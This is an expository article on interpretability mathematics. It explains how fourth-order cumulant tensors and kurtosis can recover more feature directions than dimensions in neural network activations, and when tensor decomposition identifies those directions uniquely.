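# Recovering more features than dimensions from fourth-order moments

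## Features, superposition and kurtosis

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of d numbers called an activation. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes, often starts from the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of simpler parts. Each part represents a feature, some property of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. Researchers observe only the sums. Recovering the directions from them is a statistical problem, which becomes hard when there are more directions than dimensions.

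One way to look for those directions is to use fourth-order moments, the averages of products of four coordinates. Signal-processing researchers have used them to separate mixed signals since the early 1990s. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) cites one such technique that works even when there are more sources than measurements.

### The linear model

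Write x for one activation. The model is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + noise,

or x = Az + noise for short. The feature direction aᵢ is a vector of length 1 along which the network writes feature i, and the coefficient zᵢ is the amount of feature i present in this activation. The m directions form the columns of the dictionary A, a table with d rows and m columns. A coefficient is sparse if it is zero on most inputs. The letter p stands for the probability that a given feature is active, and k for the number of features active at once, so k is about pm when all features are equally common.

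Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions 120° apart, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Apart from noise, the activation is at the origin when no feature is active, and on the line through the origin along a feature's direction when only that feature is active. A plot of many activations therefore looks like a star, with a few points between the arms where two features were active together. The arms show the three directions. Activations with thousands of dimensions can't be plotted this way, so the directions have to be found with a computed statistic.

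### Superposition

A dictionary is overcomplete when m is greater than d. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Some directions must overlap because a d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and this overlap causes interference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates interference with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in the plane. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour adds cos 72°, or about 0.31.

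Sparse features can share a dimension with few errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so that x = z₁ − z₂. Each coefficient is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder that reads a positive x as the first feature and a negative x as the second makes a mistake only when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, compared with one in a hundred if the model kept one feature and discarded the other. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

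The three directions in the plane behave the same way. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the inner products of x with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers the coefficients exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, x is the zero vector, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Sharing dimensions therefore works to the extent that such coincidences are rare.

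High-dimensional space also has much more room than the plane, because the number of directions that fit into d dimensions with every pairwise inner product below a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially in d. For a known dictionary, compressed sensing theory gives conditions for recovering a sparse z exactly from x, with d only of the order of k log(m/k). But, as Levine notes, a trained network comes without its dictionary, so anyone studying it has to infer the directions from the activations alone. Being able to read a coefficient along a known direction does not help to find an unknown one.

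### Variance, covariance and excess kurtosis

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. If a feature's coefficient equals +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0 and its variance is p. For a feature active on one input in ten, the variance is 0.1.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it measures how they vary together. For a vector x, the covariance matrix is the d×d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Two quantities can have zero covariance without being independent. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of a pair of numbers equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The product of the two numbers is always 0, so their covariance is 0,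 but they are far from independent because if one is nonzero the other must be zero. This dependence shows up in fourth-order averages. The average product of their squares is 0, whereas independent numbers with these means and variances would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Excess kurtosis is the fourth central moment of a variable (the average fourth power of its distance from the mean) divided by its squared variance, minus 3. The 3 is there to make the result zero for a Gaussian, the bell-shaped normal distribution. Positive values go with a sharp peak and heavy tails, negative values with a flat distribution such as the uniform. For the coefficient above, the fourth moment is p and the squared variance is p², so the excess kurtosis is

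1/p − 3.

The excess kurtosis is 7 at p = 0.1 and 97 at p = 0.01. It is very large for a feature that is almost always off, so it looks promising as a detector of sparse features. It is imperfect, because at p = 1/3 the formula gives exactly zero even though the variable takes only three values and is far from Gaussian.

Kurtosis also appears in the theory of why superposition arises. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model, due to Scherlis and colleagues, with independent features of equal variance and a quadratic loss. If the features have positive excess kurtosis, the best use of a limited number of dimensions can be to let features of middling importance share them. If the excess kurtosis is negative, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. This threshold at zero holds for that loss and those assumptions, under which the features that end up in superposition are the ones that kurtosis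 can pick out.

### Tensors and rank

A vector is an array of numbers with one index, a matrix has two, and a tensor can have any number. The tensors used here have four indices and so d×d×d×d entries. The simplest kind is built from a single direction, such as a = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the entries of a in pairs gives the 2×2 matrix aaᵀ, with entries 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64. Multiplying them four at a time gives the 2×2×2×2 tensor a⊗a⊗a⊗a, whose sixteen entries range from 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 to 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. Only five of the sixteen are different, because the order of the factors does not matter.

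The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such single-direction terms whose weighted sum is that tensor. For symmetric matrices this equals the usual matrix rank, which is at most d. The rank of a fourth-order tensor can exceed d, which makes fourth-order statistics interesting for overcomplete dictionaries.

For example, let the directions in the plane be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The sum of the matrices aaᵀ over these three directions has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. This matrix has rank 2, and it can be written with weight 2 on (1, 1)/√2 and weight 1 on (1, −1)/√2, although (1, −1)/√2 was not one of the original directions. The sum of the three corresponding four-index tensors has rank 3, so no two terms can reproduce it, even though the space has only two dimensions.

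### Why covariance is not enough

When the coefficients are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of x is the sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, each weighted by the variance of its coefficient, plus the noise covariance. In the earlier example of three directions 120° apart, suppose each coefficient has variance 0.1 and there is no noise. The squared first entries of a₁, a₂ and a₃ sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, the squared second entries sum to 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, and the cross terms cancel, so the covariance matrix is 0.15 times the identity matrix.

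Rotating the three directions together by any angle leaves the covariance at 0.15 times the identity. Two perpendicular features with variance 0.15 would give the same matrix, so covariance does not determine even the number of features. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of such cases, with any number of equally spaced directions in the plane, scaled so that the covariance is the identity at every rotation.

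The same holds when the directions are not evenly spaced, because any data can be whitened by a linear change of coordinates. Whitening multiplies the centred data by a matrix chosen so that the new coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0. For instance, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1, halving the first one whitens them. If we then rotate the whitened data by U, its covariance matrix becomes UIUᵀ = UUᵀ, which is still the identity I because U is a rotation. A calculation that uses only covariance therefore cannot distinguish one rotation of whitened data from another.

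Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) observe in their textbook *Independent Component Analysis* that whitening still determines about half of the unknowns when there are as many features as dimensions. An arbitrary d×d dictionary has d² unknown entries, but after whitening only a rotation remains to be found. The rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, which is a single angle when d = 2.

### Ordinary ICA and its limit of d directions

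Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the missing rotation by assuming that the coefficients are independent and not Gaussian. It builds on the intuition from the central limit theorem that a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Projecting the whitened data onto a direction that mixes several coefficients therefore gives a more Gaussian result than projecting it onto a direction that isolates one of them, where the result is exactly as non-Gaussian as that coefficient.

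Kurtosis turns the intuition into a calculation. The unnormalised version, the fourth moment of a centred variable minus three times its squared variance, is the variable's fourth cumulant. It adds up over independent variables, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies it by c⁴. At variance 1 it equals the excess kurtosis. Suppose, then, that two independent coefficients, rescaled to variance 1, each have excess kurtosis 7, and project onto a direction at angle θ from the first. The projection has excess kurtosis

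7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is 7 at 0°, about 4.4 at 30°, 3.5 at 45°, and 7 again at 90°. The peaks are at the two true directions and nowhere else, apart from their mirror images. Hyvärinen and Oja make the argument for any two nonzero kurtoses, using the absolute value when they are negative. For Gaussian coefficients the curve is flat at zero, and there is nothing to climb. In practice many ICA programs replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, because a handful of extreme samples can dominate an estimate of kurtosis. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, use such a function when they centre, whiten and rotate the activations of language models.

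The method returns one direction for each axis of the rotated space, so at most d directions, and they are orthogonal in whitened coordinates. This is correct when m = d. With the coefficients scaled to variance 1 and no noise, whitening makes AAᵀ the identity, so the rows of the whitened dictionary A are orthonormal. Because A is square, its columns, which are the features, are also orthonormal.

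When m is greater than d, the rows can still be perpendicular, but the columns cannot, because there are more than d of them. In the example with three directions, the features lie along lines 60° apart, while ICA returns two axes 90° apart. At most one axis can lie along a feature, and if one does, the other is at least 30° from every feature. Undoing the whitening may tilt the axes, but it does not add any. More data does not help either, because ICA still fits only two perpendicular axes. The classical theorem behind ICA, that the mixing is recoverable exactly when at most one source is Gaussian, covers only the case where sources do not outnumber observations (Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*).

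Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that basic ICA does not apply directly to overcomplete mixtures, but suggest that it may still be the more useful approximation in most applications because its algorithms are fast and reliable. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a compact summary of the data, but it does not help with recovering the whole dictionary.

Researchers usually look for features in language models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The dictionary can have many more than d directions, but the SAE is trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction, which alone does not guarantee that it finds the directions the language model uses.

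Fourth-order statistics might offer another way to recover more than d features, because the limit of d comes from whitening and rotating rather than from the fourth moments. In ten dimensions, a covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries and a symmetric four-index tensor has 715, and the tensor's rank can exceed the dimension. Can we recover all m feature directions from these statistics? If so, how many features can there be, how sparse must they be, how much can their directions overlap, and how independent must their coefficients be? Do the features of language models, as far as anyone can estimate them, meet those conditions?

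## How the fourth cumulant records the feature directions

The covariance matrix of an activation is a weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ plus the noise covariance, and many different dictionaries give the same sum. If the coefficients are independent, the fourth cumulant tensor is a weighted sum of the tensors aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ, with one term for every feature with a nonzero weight, however many features there are, and Gaussian noise adds nothing to it.

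### Deriving the formula

Suppose for now that every coefficient has mean zero and that there is no noise. Write E for an average over activations and x_α for coordinate α of x. The entry of the fourth cumulant tensor T at position (α, β, γ, δ) is

T_αβγδ = E[x_α x_β x_γ x_δ] − E[x_α x_β]E[x_γ x_δ] − E[x_α x_γ]E[x_β x_δ] − E[x_α x_δ]E[x_β x_γ].

The three subtracted products correspond to the three ways of splitting four coordinates into two pairs, and each is a product of two covariances. Their sum is the fourth moment of a Gaussian with the same covariance as x, so T is the part of the fourth moment of x that the covariance does not explain.

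Now substitute x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. Each term in the definition is linear in each of its four factors, a property that Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, call multilinearity, so we can expand the factors one at a time. The result is a sum over all ordered choices of four features i, j, g and h:

T = Σ c_ijgh aᵢ⊗aⱼ⊗a_g⊗a_h,

where c_ijgh is the same expression as before with the coefficients zᵢ, zⱼ, z_g and z_h in place of the coordinates of x. This sum has m⁴ terms. Independence removes all but m of them:

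- If some feature appears exactly once among the four, the term is zero. For example, E[z₁³z₂] = E[z₁³]E[z₂] = 0 because z₂ has mean zero, and each subtracted product contains the covariance of z₂ with z₁, which is also zero.
- If two features appear twice each, independence gives E[z₁²z₂²] = E[z₁²]E[z₂²]. One of the three subtracted products is exactly this, and the other two are zero, so the term cancels.
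- If the same feature appears four times, what remains is its weight, λᵢ = E[zᵢ⁴] − 3(E[zᵢ²])².

Hence

T = λ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + λₘ aₘ⊗aₘ⊗aₘ⊗aₘ.

The cancellation for two pairs needs more than zero covariance. It fails for the earlier example of two uncorrelated but dependent numbers, whose cross term is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. Mesters and Zwiernik recall that coefficients are independent exactly when their cumulants of every order from two upwards have no cross terms. The formula needs this only at order four, which is a weaker condition than independence.

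The derivation does not invert the dictionary or assume that the directions are perpendicular, so it does not require m ≤ d. Wang and Seigal state the formula for cumulants of any order r, with more sources than observations. The formula alone does not establish whether the m terms can be recovered uniquely from their sum.

*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the weights as E[zᵢ⁴] − 3. This assumes that every coefficient has variance 1 and that the length of each column sets the scale. Here the directions have length 1, so λᵢ includes the scale, and doubling a coefficient multiplies its weight by 16.

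### Gaussian noise and features with zero weight

Adding independent Gaussian noise of any covariance, known or unknown, leaves T unchanged. This follows from an equivalent definition of cumulants. Mesters and Zwiernik define the cumulant tensor of order r as the r-th derivatives of log E[exp⟨t, x⟩] at t = 0. If x is the sum of two independent vectors, the expectation is a product of two expectations, so its logarithm is a sum and the cumulants add. For a Gaussian vector with mean zero, the logarithm is a quadratic function of t, so its derivatives of order three and higher are zero.

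Other noise contributes to T. For example, independent, uniformly distributed noise on each coordinate adds a term with negative weight along each coordinate axis, as though the network had d more features.

For the same reason, a feature contributes nothing to T if its coefficient has a fourth cumulant of zero. This is true of a Gaussian coefficient, and of the earlier coefficient with values +1, −1 and 0 when it is active with probability p = 1/3. The latter can still be detected at higher orders, since its sixth cumulant is −2/9. Mesters and Zwiernik cite a classical theorem that only a Gaussian has zero cumulants at every order above some finite order.

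### The kurtosis of a projection

A d×d×d×d array is hard to picture, but we can examine it one direction at a time. Take a unit vector u, multiply each entry T_αβγδ by u_α u_β u_γ u_δ, and add up the results. This operation, a contraction, turns aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ into ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴, so

T(u, u, u, u) = Σ λᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴.

The number on the left is the fourth cumulant of the projection ⟨x, u⟩. Dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis of the projection:

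excess kurtosis of ⟨x, u⟩ = Σ λᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴ / V(u)²,

where V(u) is the variance of ⟨x, u⟩, including any noise. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for weighted sums of independent variables. Liu and Han measure this excess kurtosis on language-model activations, for random directions as well as for those found by SAEs and ICA.

For example, four features in three dimensions can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3. If all the weights equal λ, the contraction is about 1.04λ along each feature and falls to 0.44λ along the coordinate axes. Its only peaks on the sphere are the four features and their mirror images, even though there are more features than dimensions. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) plot a case with the same d and m in *Analysis of the Optimization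 Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*.

For three directions 120° apart in the plane with equal weights, however, the contraction is 9λ/8 for every u, so it gives no more information about the directions than the covariance did.

### Why the raw fourth moment is not enough

It would be simpler to skip the subtraction and look for directions in which the average of ⟨x, u⟩⁴ is large. That average is

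E[⟨x, u⟩⁴] = Σ λᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴ + 3V(u)².

The second part depends only on the covariance, and it can be much larger than the first. Suppose two features lie along the axes of the plane. Each is active with probability 0.1, and its value when active is Gaussian with variance 1, so each has a weight of 0.27. Add Gaussian noise of variance 1 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The table gives three statistics for three directions.

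| Direction u | Raw fourth moment | Fourth cumulant | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a feature | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1)/√2, the noise | 3.77 | 0.135 | 0.11 |
| (1, −1)/√2, perpendicular to the noise | 0.165 | 0.135 | 13.5 |

The raw fourth moment is largest along the noise, while the fourth cumulant is largest along the features. Excess kurtosis divides the fourth cumulant by the squared variance, V(u)², which brings back the effect of the noise that the cumulant had removed. Excess kurtosis is largest in a direction that contains neither a feature nor noise, because the variance there is so small. The direction of highest kurtosis therefore need not be a feature, even when the direction of the highest fourth cumulant is.

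Raw moments do work when V(u) is the same in every direction. Qu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the dictionary is a tight frame, meaning that the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ sum to a multiple of the identity, and that the features are equally sparse and equally strong. The term 3V(u)² is then a constant and does not move the peaks, although it can still be large. With ten features per dimension, each active on one input in a hundred, it is about as large as the contribution of a single feature along its own direction.

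### How sparsity affects the weights

The usual model of a sparse coefficient is Bernoulli-Gaussian: zᵢ is nonzero with probability p, and when it is nonzero it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Its overall variance is pσ² and its fourth moment is 3pσ⁴, so

λᵢ = 3pσ⁴ − 3p²σ⁴ = 3p(1 − p)σ⁴,

and dividing by p²σ⁴ gives an excess kurtosis of 3(1 − p)/p.

Unlike the coefficient with values +1, −1 and 0, this one has positive excess kurtosis at every p below 1. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that covers both cases. If the active values have mean zero and ordinary kurtosis K (before subtracting 3), a coefficient that is active with probability p and zero otherwise has kurtosis K/p. K is 1 for values of ±1, 9/5 for uniform values and 3 for Gaussian values, so the excess kurtosis is positive when p is below 1/3, 3/5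 and 1 respectively.

Rarer features have higher kurtosis but lower weight. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the excess kurtosis from 297 to 29,997 but cuts the weight about a hundredfold, from 0.0297σ⁴ to 0.0003σ⁴. Since the weight grows with the fourth power of strength, the rarer feature would have to be about 3.2 times as strong when active to match the weight of the more common one.

The high kurtosis of a rare feature helps only if some projection nearly isolates it. Let σ = 1, and suppose that the rest of the activation adds roughly Gaussian variance of 0.1 along the feature's direction. The projection then has excess kurtosis of about 2.5 for the common feature and only 0.03 for the rare one, although the rare feature has the higher kurtosis in isolation. Superposition normally adds such variance because features overlap. In a tight frame of equally strong and equally sparse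 features, a feature supplies only a fraction d/m of the variance along its own direction, so its contribution to the excess kurtosis is multiplied by (d/m)². With ten features per dimension, a contribution of 297 falls to about 3.

### Non-negative coefficients

The derivation assumed that the coefficients have mean zero. Many features are more naturally described by a coefficient that is zero when the property is absent and positive when it is present. Subtracting the average activation from x gives every coefficient mean zero without changing the directions. If the data are not centred, applying the formula for T leaves extra terms that involve the mean activation.

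Centring changes the weights slightly. A coefficient that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has fourth cumulant p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01 its excess kurtosis is 95, compared with 97 for the version with random signs. The excess kurtosis reaches zero at p ≈ 0.21, compared with p = 1/3 for random signs.

Such a coefficient also has a third cumulant, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), whereas the third cumulant of a symmetric coefficient is zero. The third-order cumulant tensor of the activations is then a sum of terms aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. Mesters and Zwiernik note that this tensor is the array of third central moments. It contains information about the sign of aᵢ that T lacks, because replacing aᵢ with −aᵢ reverses the sign of the third-order term but leaves the fourth-order term unchanged. T therefore merges two features with opposite directions into a single term.

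### The kurtosis threshold for sharing dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues derived the result mentioned earlier, that features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds the Gaussian value. In their toy model the features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to predict a weighted sum of their squares, Σ gᵢzᵢ², where gᵢ is the importance of feature i. It writes feature i along a vector wᵢ in d dimensions, whose length it can choose, then squares the d coordinates and adds them up, along with a constant. With K = E[zᵢ⁴] and the best constant, the expected squared error is

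(K − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − gᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first part is the cost of representing features at the wrong strength, and the second is the cost of interference. Only the first grows with K, so heavy-tailed features make it worth accepting some interference in order to represent more of them.

To measure the sharing, Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of a feature as ‖wᵢ‖⁴ divided by the sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all j, including i itself. It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and 2/3 for each of three equally long vectors 120° apart, and the capacities add up to at most d. In the optimal solution for K above 3, there is a cutoff c such that features with importance above c get a full dimension each, those below 2c/(K − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. The two limits coincide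 at K = 3, and for K at or below 3 the best solution gives a dimension to each of the d most important features and drops the rest. For Bernoulli-Gaussian features with p = 0.01, K is 300, so features with importance between about c/150 and c share dimensions.

The general pattern holds in some other small models. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features in three dimensions, using quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations. Capacity jumped between 0 and 1 at low kurtosis and changed more smoothly at high kurtosis. They also examined the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reconstructs its inputs. Many of its features had a capacity close to 1/2, presumably because pairs of them pointed in opposite directions, and even a feature far more important than the others could share a dimension. The exact boundaries therefore depend on the task.

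The result suggests a mechanism for trained language models but does not provide a test. High kurtosis does not show that a feature is in superposition, since an important feature gets its own dimension and an unimportant one gets none. Shared features in a real network may not all have high kurtosis either, because real features are neither identically distributed nor, in general, independent, and training may not reach the optimum. Shi and colleagues also describe work in which random initialisation and regularisation cause single neurons to respond to several features even though the network has room for all of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents it as likely that superposition carries over to real networks, but as much less certain that the geometry does.

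A network may also leave out some features, and no statistic of the activations can then recover their directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a similar toy model in which all features are equally important, and finds that some have vectors of nearly zero length, depending on the data and the width.

In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, every shared feature has positive excess kurtosis and so a positive weight in T, but the weights can differ greatly. The squared length of a shared feature's vector is c times its capacity, so its weight is proportional to the square of its capacity. A feature with a capacity of a tenth of a dimension has about a hundredth of the weight of one with nearly a full dimension.

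## When the fourth cumulant fixes the directions and when it does not

When the coefficients are independent, recovering the features from the fourth cumulant tensor T means splitting T into its terms λᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. This can fail in several ways. Two different dictionaries may give the same tensor. There may be only one dictionary but no fast algorithm for finding it. Or a fast algorithm may exist but require a more precise estimate of T than any realistic number of activations can provide.

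A dictionary is identifiable from T if no other dictionary with the same number of features or fewer gives the same tensor, apart from those that only reorder the features or flip their signs. This definition assumes that the tensor is known exactly and computing time is unlimited, so identifiability is a minimum requirement for any recovery method.

### Counting unknowns

A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 free parameters, such as the one angle that fixes a direction in the plane. The weight adds one more, so m features have md unknowns. The tensor has d(d+1)(d+2)(d+3)/24 distinct entries, and there are at least as many entries as unknowns when

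m ≤ (d+1)(d+2)(d+3)/24.

For large d, the right-hand side is about d³/24. In ten dimensions, 71 features have 710 unknowns, just under the tensor's 715 entries. In a thousand dimensions, the limit is about 42 million features.

Counting equations and unknowns can rule out uniqueness but cannot prove it. For example, a covariance matrix in ten dimensions has 55 distinct entries and two features have only 20 unknowns, but many pairs of features give the same matrix. For the tensor, we need a theorem to show that the count is a reliable guide.

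### The uniqueness theorem

Alexander and Hirschowitz proved in 1995 how many single-direction terms a typical symmetric tensor needs. At order four this number, the generic rank, is the limit above rounded up to a whole number, except in three, four and five dimensions, where it is one higher. In *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015) proved that if m is strictly less than (d+1)(d+2)(d+3)/24, a generic sum of m terms has only one decomposition into m terms. The only exception at order four is eight features in four dimensions, where exactly two dictionaries give the same tensor.

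So T determines 71 generic features in ten dimensions, as well as their number. Uniqueness is rare at the generic rank. The survey *The Hitchhiker guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) reports that Galuppi and Mella found every case in which a generic symmetric tensor has a unique shortest decomposition, and none of them has order four.

The theorem does not require the directions to be nearly perpendicular. Sparsity matters only through its effect on the weights, which must be nonzero. The known fast algorithms with guarantees can recover only on the order of d² features, far fewer than the theorem allows.

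### What "generic" leaves out

A property holds for generic dictionaries if every exception satisfies some fixed polynomial equations. Wang and Seigal point out that a dictionary drawn at random from a continuous distribution then has the property with probability one. For example, three directions in three-dimensional space lie in one plane only if a certain determinant is zero, which happens with probability zero when the directions are drawn this way.

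Coplanar features are also the simplest exception to the theorem. Within a plane the tensor has five distinct entries, while three features have six unknowns. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 with weights 1, 1 and 4. For u = (x, y), the contraction T(u, u, u, u) is the left-hand side of the identity

x⁴ + y⁴ + (x + y)⁴ = [(2x + y)⁴ + (x + 2y)⁴ + (x − y)⁴]/9.

The right-hand side is the contraction for three different features, with directions (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5 and (1, −1)/√2 and weights 25/9, 25/9 and 4/9. Because the contraction determines a symmetric tensor, both dictionaries give the same T. Infinitely many other dictionaries do too, since five equations in six unknowns leave a curve of solutions.

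Adding more dimensions or features does not fix this. If three features with nonzero weights lie in a common plane, we can replace their three terms with three different ones, leaving the rest of the sum alone, without changing T. So T may not determine a dictionary in a thousand dimensions, even when the number of features is far below the limit of 42 million.

It is unclear how far we can rely on genericity here, because training does not draw directions at random and may push them towards special arrangements, as it does in small models. Chiantini and colleagues also give a criterion for testing whether a particular decomposition is unique, which is more useful for checking a given candidate dictionary than a result about almost all dictionaries.

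Wang and Seigal consider three directions proportional to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, t). The directions are linearly independent and identifiable when t ≠ 0, but at t = 0 they lie in a plane and are not identifiable. At t = 0.001 the exact tensor still determines them uniquely, but recovering them depends on differences between tensor entries that may be too small to estimate accurately from a finite sample.

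### Using the covariance to find a missing direction

The full distribution of the activations contains more information than T. Wang and Seigal recall a theorem of Eriksson and Koivunen that applies when the coefficients are independent and none is Gaussian. For any m, the distribution then determines the dictionary if and only if no two directions lie on the same line. The three coplanar features above are therefore identifiable from the distribution, though not from its fourth cumulant. Two features with opposite directions do lie on one line, so even the full distribution does not distinguish them.

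If two independent coefficients are Gaussian, we can't identify their features' directions, because we can mix the coefficients into two other independent Gaussians with different directions. The directions of the non-Gaussian features are still determined. Wang and Seigal work out the remaining case, where exactly one coefficient is Gaussian.

The Gaussian feature is absent from T but still contributes to the covariance. Suppose a feature along a = (1, 0) has variance 0.1 and a Gaussian feature along (1, 1)/√2 has variance 1. The covariance matrix has rows (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Decomposing T gives the direction a but not the variance of its coefficient. We then subtract c aaᵀ from the covariance matrix, choosing c so that the remainder has rank one. The determinant of the remainder, (0.6 − c) × 0.5 − 0.25, is zero only at c = 0.1. Every entry of the remainder is then 0.5, which gives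 the Gaussian feature's direction, (1, 1)/√2.

With more features the procedure is the same. Decomposing T gives m − 1 directions. Subtracting the right multiples of the m − 1 known matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ from the covariance then leaves a rank-one matrix, which gives the last direction. Wang and Seigal prove that, when no two directions are collinear and one coefficient may be Gaussian, the directions are identifiable if and only if the span of all m matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ contains no other matrix of the form bbᵀ.

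Their example of failure uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), without rescaling to length 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent exponential variables and r₁ and r₂ independent standard Gaussians, and let the activation be

x = (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂).

One description has coefficients s₁ and s₂ − r₁ + r₂ along the axes, and the Gaussian coefficient r₁ + r₂ along (1, 1). Another has s₁ + r₁ and s₂ along the axes, and the Gaussian coefficient r₂ along (1, 2). Both descriptions have three independent coefficients and give identical data, so no statistic of any order can distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 2).

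For a generic dictionary, the last direction is identifiable if m, which includes the Gaussian feature, is at most d(d − 1)/2. This limit comes from counting dimensions in the space of symmetric d×d matrices, which has dimension d(d + 1)/2. The rank-one matrices form a d-dimensional surface in this space, and a generic m-dimensional span starts to meet that surface at unwanted points once m + d exceeds d(d + 1)/2. Two features in two dimensions and four in three dimensions are also identifiable, although they exceed the limit by one. For d ≥ 4 and one feature above the limit, generic dictionaries are not identifiable if d leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. For other d, some dictionaries are identifiable and some are not, each with positive probability. With two or more features above the limit, identifiability fails.

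In ten dimensions the limit is 45 features, compared with 71 for non-Gaussian features determined from T alone. The limit is so much lower because the last direction has to come from the covariance. The same subtraction can recover a sparse feature whose fourth cumulant is zero, such as one with a ±1 coefficient at p = 1/3, provided that it is the only feature missing from T and the covariance contains no other noise.

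Wang and Seigal tested the procedure with exact cumulants in six to nine dimensions, running 1,000 trials for each number of features. The average error was low up to the predicted limit and rose beyond it. They also applied the procedure to 7×7-pixel patches of photographs, which are vectors in 49 dimensions, fitting 114 features separately to two sets of 400,000 patches. The two dictionaries looked alike, and the two estimates of the Gaussian direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This is evidence of stability, but there is no known true dictionary of image patches to check the results against.

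### Equally spaced directions in the plane

Three directions 120° apart fail for the same reason as any three coplanar features, but their symmetry makes the failure easier to see. Suppose that m directions lie along equally spaced lines in the plane, all with weight λ, and let u make an angle θ with the first. The contraction is λ times the sum of cos⁴(θ − jπ/m) over j = 0, …, m − 1. Since

cos⁴φ = 3/8 + (1/2)cos 2φ + (1/8)cos 4φ,

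each line contributes a constant 3/8 and two waves. For m ≥ 3 the waves from the different lines cancel, and the sum is 3m/8 at every θ. This gives the 9/8 found earlier for three lines, and 15/8 for five. With two perpendicular lines the cos 4φ terms do not cancel, which is why ordinary ICA can find their orientation from kurtosis.

The five directions of a regular pentagon lie along five lines spaced 36° apart, so T does not depend on how the pentagon is rotated. Randomly chosen directions have probability zero of forming this arrangement, but it does occur in trained networks, where the optimiser can favour it. Levine describes how the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learn opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, depending on the sparsity and importance of the features. Levine compares their training problem to the Thomson problem of spreading electric charges over a sphere,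 whose solutions also include regular polytopes.

The variance is also the same in every direction in the plane, so the excess kurtosis is too. If each coefficient has excess kurtosis κ, every projection has excess kurtosis 3κ/(2m). For ±1 coefficients active one time in a hundred, κ is 97, and every projection of the pentagon has an excess kurtosis of about 29. A search for high kurtosis would find every direction strongly non-Gaussian and could not distinguish the features from other directions.

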